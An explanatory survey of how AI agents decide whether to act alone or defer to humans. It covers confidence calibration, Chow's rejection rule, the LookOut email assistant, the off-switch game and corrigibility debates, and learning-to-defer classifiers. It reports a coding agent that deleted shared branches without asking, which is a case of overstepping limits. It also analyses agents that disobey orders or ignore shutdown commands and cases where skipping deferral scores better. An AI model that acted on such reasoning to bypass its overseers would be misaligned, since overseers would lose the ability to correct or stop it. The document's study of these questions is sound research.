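# When AI agents act alone and when they ask: deferral based on the agent's own uncertainty

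## Confidence, calibration and the threshold for asking

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps. It reads a file, runs a command or sends a message, then uses the result to choose the next step. At each step it can act on its own or hand the decision to a person or a stronger system. Researchers call this handover *deferral*. Many agents base this choice partly on *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely an answer, an action or a whole task is to turn out right. The mathematics of this approach comes from research on pattern recognition in the 1950s.

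Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, logged a case in which a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a software project, and they can be kept on the user's own computer or on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

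The agent could have asked a *clarifying question*, a request for information about what the user wants, such as which branches the programmer had in mind. It could also have prepared the deletion and passed it to a supervisor for approval. This is *escalation*, or deferral in the middle of a task. Or it could have left the branches alone and named nobody to take over, which is *abstention*. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models use uncertainty, treats abstention as the most basic of these responses and well-chosen questions as the most advanced, since an agent has to learn which question will reduce its doubt. Each response needs a trigger, usually confidence that falls below a set level, the *threshold*.

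### Reading confidence out of a language model

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 ways of estimating confidence in medical consultations and sorts them into three groups: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among samples.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer can serve as a measure of confidence in that answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. They found that a weakness of this score is its dependence on the text before the answer. When they changed only that text and kept each answer fixed, across five open models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 after the bare question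 and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

Asking the model for a number is simpler, and it works even where outside users cannot see the probabilities. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a percentage before they attempted each question and again after they answered it. The drawback is that the answer depends on how the request is worded. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tried three wordings on five models: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass. If the three measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in much the same order. The highest rank correlation between any two was 0.247, where 1 means an identical order and 0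 means no relation. The numbers also clustered near the top of the scale, with 13,121 of 15,000 replies at 90 or above. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

A developer can also estimate confidence from agreement among samples, without access to the model's probabilities and without asking the model how confident it is. The developer runs the same question many times with some randomness switched on and counts how often the most common answer comes up, so 45 matching answers out of 50 give a confidence of 0.9. This takes 50 runs instead of one, and the developer also has to decide what counts as a match. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" should count as one answer. Matching actions is harder, because whether two actions are equivalent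 depends on their consequences in the task at hand. For example, two delete commands can differ by only one character, yet one deletes the shared branches and the other doesn't.

Some methods fall between these families. In one, usually called P(True), the model classifies its own answer as true or false, and the probability it assigns to "true" is used as the confidence. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also train a small classifier, called a probe, that uses those activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

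### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches frequency: of the actions to which an agent gives 80% confidence, 80% turn out right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort N predictions into bins of similar confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and average the gaps:

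ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc_b is the share of them that were right, and conf_b is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

It is easy to read too much into a low ECE, because a strong model can look well calibrated partly by making fewer mistakes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right a share a of the time. Its ECE is |a − q|. If two such models give every answer a confidence of 0.95, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35, even though they express confidence in the same way. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of real models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be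 worse.

An agent that must decide when to ask also needs higher confidence in its successes than in its failures. This is called *discrimination*. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

Take two agents that each face ten cases, get seven right and get three wrong.

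| | Confidence in the 7 successes | Confidence in the 3 failures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1 |

Agent A reports 70% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds at seven, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three failures. Agent B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.8% and an accuracy of 70%, but a threshold of 97% separates all its successes from its failures. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate is always calibrated but never informative.

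In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 separated its right answers from its wrong ones about equally well on trivia questions and logic puzzles, but its calibration error was about six times as large on the puzzles. The confidence percentages it gave after answering had an AUROC of about 0.70 in both subjects, while the ECE was 0.077 on the trivia and 0.472 on the puzzles. On mathematics, the AUROC of the model's confidence was 0.500 before it tried a problem, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. An agent that decides whether to ask before it has attempted anything may therefore be relying on the less informative estimate, although on the logic puzzles the earlier estimate was better by both measures.

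Ghosh and colleagues found something close to Agent A. On the 842 questions for which they had every kind of estimate, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and agreement among ten samples had 0.070, so stated confidence looked better calibrated. But agreement had a resolution of 0.064, against 0.032 for stated confidence. Resolution measures how far the accuracy within each group of similar confidence departs from overall accuracy, and higher is better. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and in nine of ten combinations of model and task the stated confidence, once calibrated, never rose above 0.50. Because it stayed near the average, its calibration error was low, but it did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement also had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. This score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower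 is better, and it rewards both calibration and resolution.

Whether stated confidence or token probability performs better can depend on how the token probabilities are measured. Kim and Kang report an average AUROC of 0.702 for stated confidence. On the same answers, token probabilities scored 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the original prompt.

### What a mistake costs and what a question costs

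Whether a confidence of 0.8 is high enough for an agent to act alone depends on what happens if it is wrong. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recounts that Chow derived the optimal classifier for a fixed penalty on declining to answer in 1957, and the relationship between the error rate and the rejection rate in 1970.

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of asking, which covers the human's time and the delay. A right action costs nothing. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average. If it asks, and the human always knows the answer, the cost is c_l. Asking is cheaper when

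(1 − p)c_w > c_l, or p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a wrong deletion carries a penalty of 4 and an interruption a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. If they are equal, it drops to zero and the agent never asks.

Applied to the ten cases above, the rule makes Agent A ask every time, because 0.70 is below 0.75. That costs 10. It is the right decision given what Agent A has to go on, since acting every time would produce three mistakes and cost 12. Agent B, with its inflated numbers, clears the threshold on all ten cases and pays the 12. But Agent B is the one worth repairing. Somebody with a set of labelled past cases could learn that 0.95 from this agent means failure and 0.99 means success, and after that correction it would ask three times and pay 3. No such correction exists for Agent A.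 (The repair lasts only as long as new cases resemble the old ones.)

The agent needs to know only whether its probability of being right is above the threshold for acting, not the exact figure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps when the threshold is moderate, but much less when mistakes are very harmful. If wrongly deleting a shared branch is a hundred times as bad as asking a question, the threshold is 0.99, and 300 labelled cases at that accuracy contain about three errors, too few to tell 0.99 from 0.98 reliably.

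*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) also shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The equivalent for a coding agent would be separate thresholds for reading and deleting a file, which would make sense even with accurate estimates because a mistaken deletion usually does more harm than a mistaken read.

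The answer-or-pass wording that Ghosh and colleagues used contains a threshold of this kind. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models nevertheless passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Either the stated confidence or the decision to pass was wrong, and an agent's designer would have to know which before relying on either.

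So far the human has been infallible. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies this as the special assumption behind Chow's rule: it is the case of deferral in which the second decision-maker is always right. Suppose instead that the human is right with probability q, and that a human's mistake costs as much as the agent's. Asking now costs c_l + (1 − q)c_w, and the agent should defer when

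(1 − p)c_w > c_l + (1 − q)c_w, or p < q − c_l/c_w.

With q = 0.9 and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65, so Agent A, at 0.70, should now act every time. The same accounting works when the second opinion comes from a larger model instead of a person. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) scores a chain of models by adding the error of whichever model gives the final answer to the cost of running the chain that far.

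In the formula, q should be the human's accuracy on the cases the agent would hand over, which are often hard for people too. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time overall but 70% of the time on the difficult cases, the threshold for those cases falls to 0.45. In the example of the programmer with the old branches, q is close to 1 because the question is about the programmer's own intention.

### Choosing how much to handle alone

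Often nobody can quantify the harm of a mistake. A designer can then set an acceptable error rate and let the agent handle as many cases as possible without exceeding it, an approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents alongside Chow's. Or the designer can limit deferrals to the number a human reviewer has time for, such as fifty a day. Both approaches are forms of *selective prediction*, in which the system acts when its confidence reaches a threshold and defers otherwise. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system handles itself. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence is informative, also lowers the error rate on the cases the system handles.

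*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that accepts all its right answers before any wrong one. If a system's overall accuracy is *a* and its coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, is *c*, the ideal accuracy is 1 for *c* up to *a* and *a*/*c* beyond that. With *a* = 0.7, a perfect ranking gives no errors up to 70% coverage, 87.5% accuracy at 80% coverage and 70% accuracy at full coverage. Agent B follows this curve exactly. Agent A has no basis for choosing which cases to keep, so its expected accuracy is 70% at any coverage.

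Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a real system and the ideal to several sources, including noise that no model could remove, a model too weak for the task, and confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order. Common recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the confidence scale. They can correct the level at which an agent stops, as with Agent B, but they rarely change how it ranks cases. In the experiments, temperature scaling, a standard method of this type, improved calibration but not the ranking. Better ranking required richer information about each case or a combination of several models.

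*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows how large the shortfall can be. It analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement with itself in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. Using the values above, an agent that acted on such agreement would have an expected loss of 0.48 × 4 = 1.92 per case, nearly twice the loss of 1 from asking every time. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step, did best, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong. Its expected loss would be 1.12 per case, still slightly more than that of asking. A smaller check on three Claude models found the same overconfidence in the strongest of them. The GPT and Claude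 models also sometimes settled on the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

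## What a question is worth in an email assistant and in the off-switch game

Chow's rule assumes that every mistake costs the same and that the agent can only act or ask. An email assistant can also do nothing, and some of its mistakes annoy the user more than others. To compare such choices, decision theorists give each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good it is. They rate each option by its expected utility, the average over its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A question then has a value too:

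value of asking = expected utility of choosing after the answer − expected utility of the best choice now − cost of asking

The first two terms together give the *value of information*. It is zero when no possible answer would change the agent's choice, however uncertain the agent is. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sketches the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. For such an agent, the only reason not to ask is the utility lost by asking. That loss is central to LookOut, an email assistant from the 1990s, but absent from the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine would let people turn it off.

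### When LookOut should interrupt

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook that read each message the user opened and offered to schedule any meeting it mentioned. Its text classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them about scheduling, and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to make an appointment or see the calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

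Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, depending on whether LookOut acts and whether the user wants the service. If LookOut can also ask, there are two more outcomes, because the user may or may not want the service. The paper gives these utilities only as symbols, so the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
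| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Acting has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Doing nothing has 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p. The two are equal at p = 2/3, so without the option of asking, LookOut should act above that probability and stay quiet below it. In general, let h be the harm of an unwanted action (the utility of doing nothing minus that of acting, when the user doesn't want the service) and b the benefit of a wanted one (the utility of acting minus that of doing nothing, when the user does). The threshold is then

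p* = h / (h + b).

In the table h is 1 and b is 0.5. Asking has a value of 0.9 whatever the user wants, because it leads to the right outcome but subtracts 0.1. It has the highest expected value when p is between 0.2 and 0.9, so LookOut should ask in that range, do nothing below it, and act above it. If asking subtracts c and always gets a correct answer, the two thresholds are c/b and 1 − c/h. The upper one is Chow's rule again, and the lower one exists because LookOut can also do nothing. Asking helps most at p = 2/3, where acting and doing nothing are equally good and asking adds 0.23 after the subtraction.

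LookOut accounts for the user's attention through the utilities. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone absorbed in another task, so LookOut needs a higher probability that the user wants the service before it acts. A larger screen reduces the harm because the window hides less of it. If that raises the utility of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the threshold between asking and acting falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear. If the utility of doing nothing for a user who wants the service drops from 0.5 to 0, LookOut should start asking at a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

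Asking also interrupts the user. If the penalty for interrupting is 0.3 instead of 0.1, asking is the best choice only at probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, and if the penalty is more than 1/3, asking is never the best choice.

After deciding to interrupt, an assistant still has to choose when. Horvitz logged how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. The delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. If the user ignored a question, it disappeared after a wait that depended on p. LookOut also had a less disruptive response to some kinds of doubt. When it couldn't work out a meeting's day and time, it displayed the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

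LookOut's thresholds work as intended only if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, and Horvitz reports no test of this. If the classifier outputs 0.95 for messages where users want help only 70% of the time, LookOut will act where it should ask. The design limited the harm from such errors because users could set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves, and the worst result of a wrong guess was an unsaved appointment they had to close.

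### How people decide whether to ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people weigh questions in a similar way. It models the choice between acting and asking with *expected regret*, which is how much someone can expect to lose by taking the best available action now instead of choosing with full information. Expected regret equals the value of information when the answer removes all doubt.

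In the first experiment, 125 people read scenarios such as one in which a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, mention only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wants. With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they had no idea what the customer liked than when they had a good idea. With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and uncertain participants tended to list everything instead.

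LookOut switches abruptly from one response to another at each threshold. In the model that Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted to these choices, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret R:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3.6 × (R − 0.18)))

When the customer's taste is unknown, the fitted regret is about 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one, so the chance of a question is roughly 62% and 44%, respectively. The 0.18 could represent the burden of asking, but the experiments never varied that burden, so they can't show whether people ask less when an interruption is more disruptive, the part of the calculation Horvitz cared about most.

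A second experiment fits the theory less well. Participants imagined a friend telling them to get a pot from the cabinet, in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Across this and similar scenarios, some uncertainty raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points out of 100 compared with none. More uncertainty didn't raise it further, although expected regret should rise because a guess among three cabinets is wrong more often than a guess between two. Higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4.5 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this as a soft threshold, where people first decide whether they know enough to act and only then compare actions.

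### The off-switch game

LookOut waited for an answer because its programmers built it that way. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the same calculation to study whether a machine that could bypass its human overseer would have any reason not to. They worried that a machine that takes its objective for granted may have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve that objective once somebody has switched it off.

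In the game, a robot considers one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows U.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who judges perfectly allows the action only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The value of information is the difference, 4, so the robot has a reason to leave the off switch enabled even though it thinks the action is probably good.

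Now let the human err at rate e, blocking some good actions and allowing some bad ones. Deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

If the human errs 10% of the time, the value of deferring is 5. At an error rate of 40% it is 2, the same as acting. This is the earlier rule for a fallible human with the penalty for asking set to zero. Deferring is better than acting only when the human is more likely than the robot to be right.

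A robot that is certain of an action's value also gains nothing by deferring. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 from deferring to a perfect judge. If the judge errs 10% of the time, the robot expects only 9 from deferring, so it acts. The robot makes the same calculation when its certainty is mistaken. If the action is really the 60–40 gamble above, acting yields 2 on average and deferring to the same fallible judge would have yielded 5, but the robot cannot tell this from its own beliefs.

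Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational. In a version where the human signals preferences that the robot then has to estimate, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

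Real people err less when more is at stake. To represent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and let it rise smoothly from near 0 for very bad actions to near 1 for very good ones. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, so its average E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's overrulings depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random. Their example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the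 toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a smooth error model, and shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot very unsure strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. The robot in the off-switch game therefore needs well-calibrated confidence as much as LookOut did, though here the confidence is about what people want.

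The incentive to ask can also be very small. Neth works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an assistant can book a hotel immediately or ask the user first. If the hotel's value to the user is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60, booking immediately is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. In that second case, booking immediately would be better if asking reduced the value by more than 0.5, or if a faulty microphone swapped yes and no more than about 1.2% of the time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the game's main results depend on getting feedback without any loss, which LookOut's designers could not assume.

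### Disobedience, wrong beliefs and refusing to learn

In the original game the human decides once. Over many decisions, an agent learns what the human wants from each order it receives, so it has less reason to defer. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defend this outcome in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They prove that a robot which infers the human's preferences from orders, and acts on its best estimate, does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and better if the human sometimes gives bad orders. Over time it follows only the orders that serve the human best. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

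The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions, with ten features that mattered to the human. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models contained irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features people care about should therefore include extra ones rather than risk omitting some that matter.

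Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each order, taken alone, is the best action under some set of preferences that its model allows. If the model is adequate, nearly every order should pass. If too many fail, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved performance when features were missing and did not reduce it when none were.

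Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the test misses errors elsewhere in the system. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a human and a machine share an objective that only the human knows.) Suppose a fault makes the robot treat two actions as one, and it performs the worse of the two whenever it chooses this merged action. During the trial period, the human keeps ordering the better action and the robot records perfect predictions, so it passes the test and then does the wrong thing indefinitely.

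Carey's main example shows how an order can fail to inform an agent. An AI system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on preferences that only the human knows. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The error coincides with the −50 case 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the good cases can make up.

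Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty system treats the command as evidence about the human's preferences, but it gives no probability to an error in its own reward function, so no order can correct that error. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey a shutdown command, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any system that ignores the order. This works only if the system can't avoid situations where the command is available.

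This objection doesn't refute the theorems, because they assume correct beliefs, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecified models for later work. Carey's examples are invented, so they don't show how common such faults are. But people mostly need an off switch when something else has failed, and Carey argues that it shouldn't then depend on the agent's beliefs being correct. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that has verified code and can override the rest of the system, together with an agent that has no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a design could fit within CIRL.

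Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that when a person urgently tells an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human preferences should become more willing to stop. On this view, anyone who expects such an agent to carry on into catastrophe must first show that it would be badly confused about those preferences or largely indifferent to them. Carey's faulty system is confused in this way, so Thorstad and Carey disagree partly about how likely such faults are. Thorstad's argument also covers less than the off-switch game does, because it only gives an agent a reason to stop when told. That doesn't help if the human doesn't know that anything is wrong and the agent doesn't ask.

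Neth questions the assumption that an agent would want the answer. Good's theorem applies only if the agent is certain it will update correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that thinks it might update wrongly can have good reason to refuse free information. Agents built to give extra weight to the worst case may also refuse it, since an answer might mislead them. Developers could decide not to build such cautious agents, but Neth answers that many people are cautious in this way and would want their assistants to be too.

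### When the human knows less than the agent

All these objections involve some error or unusual attitude in the human or the machine. Garber and colleagues find that an AI assistant sometimes doesn't defer even when it and the human are rational and share the same goal, if each sees only part of the situation.

In their File Deletion Game, the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for deleting some files, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

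| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. The human should then refuse on version 1.0, where approval would yield −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human and assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and so refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

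An assistant may ask a human less often when the human is better informed. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant's best policy is to ask every time if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the full version number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the average result improves from 1 to 4/3.

Garber and colleagues argue that even policies that give the human the highest possible payoff can be a concern, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people want. They add that a designer might accept a lower score in exchange for an assistant that always asks. They also concede that they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. *Human Control* (2023) reaches a related result by a different method. It lists conditions under which an agent of this cooperative type shuts down when it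 should, including that the agent knows what the human has observed.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows both the version and the code type approves only the two good combinations, and the average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Sharing only part of the information can make the assistant defer less. In one of their constructions, a single extra message turns an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. The coding agent with the old branches would therefore need to list the branches it had matched in its request for approval and state that they were on the shared server.

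## Classifiers that learn which cases to leave to a human expert

The calculations so far mostly used a single error rate for a fallible human, but a radiologist or a fraud analyst is better at some cases than at others. *Learning to defer* methods estimate an expert's reliability on each case from records of the expert's past answers. Most of these systems are classifiers, programs that assign an input such as an X-ray to one of a fixed set of classes.

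Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They treated the machine and the human as two experts sharing the work, and trained the system to minimise a loss, a measure of how badly it performs. The loss added the machine's error, weighted by the probability of keeping the case, to the human's error, weighted by the probability of deferring. The general approach has lasted better than this particular loss. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag tried their own version of this loss on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the system learned never to defer. During training, the classifier's loss fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, so keeping every case gave the lowest training loss.

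### Comparing two chances of being right

Mozannar and Sontag describe the system with two functions. The classifier h(x) gives an answer for the input x. The rejector r(x) is 0 when that answer stands and 1 when the expert decides instead. If y is the right answer and m the expert's answer, the system loss is

L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) × 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here E is the average over cases, 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and ℓ and ℓ_exp are the costs of leaving the decision to the classifier and to the expert. With a constant ℓ_exp this becomes the problem that Chow's rule solves. If every mistake costs 1, whoever makes it, L is the share of cases that the machine and expert together get wrong. The best rule is then the earlier one for a fallible human, with no charge for asking and a separate reliability for each case: defer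 when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on this input, and the right side is the probability of the most likely class. If the two are equal, the case goes to the expert.

This rule can reverse the choices that a confidence threshold makes. Take two X-rays and a threshold of 0.8:

| | Model's confidence | Expert's reliability | Threshold of 0.8 | Optimal rule |
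|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A | 0.70 | 0.60 | defer | keep |
| X-ray B | 0.90 | 0.98 | keep | defer |

The threshold leads to 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 expected mistakes over the two X-rays, and the optimal rule leads to 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32. No threshold can match the optimal rule, because it would have to be at most 0.70 to keep A and above 0.90 to hand over B. The best threshold keeps both, with 0.40 expected mistakes.

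### A network with a "defer" class

A simple way to apply the rule is to train one model to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compare their outputs. But the classifier then learns to do reasonably well on all cases, including those that will go to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag simulated two groups of cases, with an expert who was good at one group and a classifier that could only separate classes with a flat boundary. The classifier did best when it ignored the expert's group and fitted its boundary to the other. They also trained a single model to classify only the cases that the expert got wrong and to learn when to defer. Over 200 random versions of this set-up, the system was on average 6.4 points more accurate with this model than with two separate models.

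Training cannot minimise the number of mistakes directly, because a small change to a network usually leaves that number unchanged and so gives no hint of which way to adjust it. Researchers use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag add one output to the network, so that a problem with K classes has K + 1 outputs, the last of which means "defer". A softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities p that add up to 1. The loss on one case is

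−log p_y − 1{m = y} × log p_defer.

When the expert was wrong, the second term disappears and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. When the expert was right, the loss also falls as p_defer rises. In use, the system defers if p_defer is at least as large as every class probability.

To see why this works, let q be the expert's chance of being right and η_k the true probability of class k. On average the loss is lowest when

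p_k = η_k / (1 + q) and p_defer = q / (1 + q).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so comparing them amounts to comparing q with the largest η_k. With two possible diagnoses, the ideal outputs for X-ray A are 0.44 and 0.19 for the diagnoses and 0.38 for deferral, so the system diagnoses it itself. For X-ray B they are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49, so it defers. This surrogate loss is *consistent*, meaning that a model flexible enough to minimise it completely will make the optimal decisions.

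The single network also needed less data. When trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest, it reached a system accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for two separate models.

A combined system can be accurate but unfair. In a test on detecting abusive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often non-abusive tweets in African-American English were flagged than others. The gap in false-positive rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when two separate models decided who handled each tweet. Training a single network did not significantly reduce the gap.

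### Estimating the expert's reliability

A system can defer correctly without knowing q exactly, but a hospital needs the actual value to weigh the benefit of a second opinion against its price, as does anyone who wants to know how risky the expert's answer is. Rearranging the formula above gives q = p_defer / (1 − p_defer).

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, noticed that the softmax can give p_defer a value above one half. If p_defer is 0.6, the expert's estimated chance of being right is 1.5, which isn't a probability. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on half the classes and 20% on the others. The estimate exceeded 1 for 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. Capping these values at 1 left an expected calibration error of 0.076 and made many decisions look risk-free.

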